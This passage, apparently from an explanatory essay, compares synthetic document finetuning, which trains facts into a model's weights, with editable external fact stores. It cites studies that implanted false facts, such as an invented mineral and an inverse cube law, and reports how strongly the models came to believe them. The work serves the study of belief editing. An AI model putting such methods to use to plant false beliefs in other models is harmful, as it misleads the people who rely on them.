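Naming the source, which Sutradhar and Roger score as a failure, is then an advantage, and so is the shallowness of the edit. If an entry is wrong, the owner can delete it, and the next answer no longer uses it. Undoing SDF means going back to an earlier copy of the model, and the training also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models brought up the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions, although mixing in web pages and adding a special prefix to the documents reduced this. In Sutradhar and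 Roger's tests, the original model gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, a 0.8% probability of being real. Training on facts in prompts raised this to 11.6%, and ordinary SDF on a single fact raised it to 34.3% on average.

Resistance to implanted facts is also partly good. Both studies used false facts, so a model that gives up the inverse cube law when challenged is correcting an error. Real updates are usually more plausible, so models may retain them better, but these results don't establish how much better.

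The model's lack of belief matters more when the new fact should influence work that the program doesn't check. In the smart-oven task, a model could write code that sets the temperature to 350°F without stating that cakes bake at that temperature. If a store held a different temperature, a search based on the wording of each step could easily miss the conflict. SDF usually handled such tasks because the new fact was in the weights. With a frozen model, the editor would have to put the fact in the prompt from the start or write a separate check for the code.
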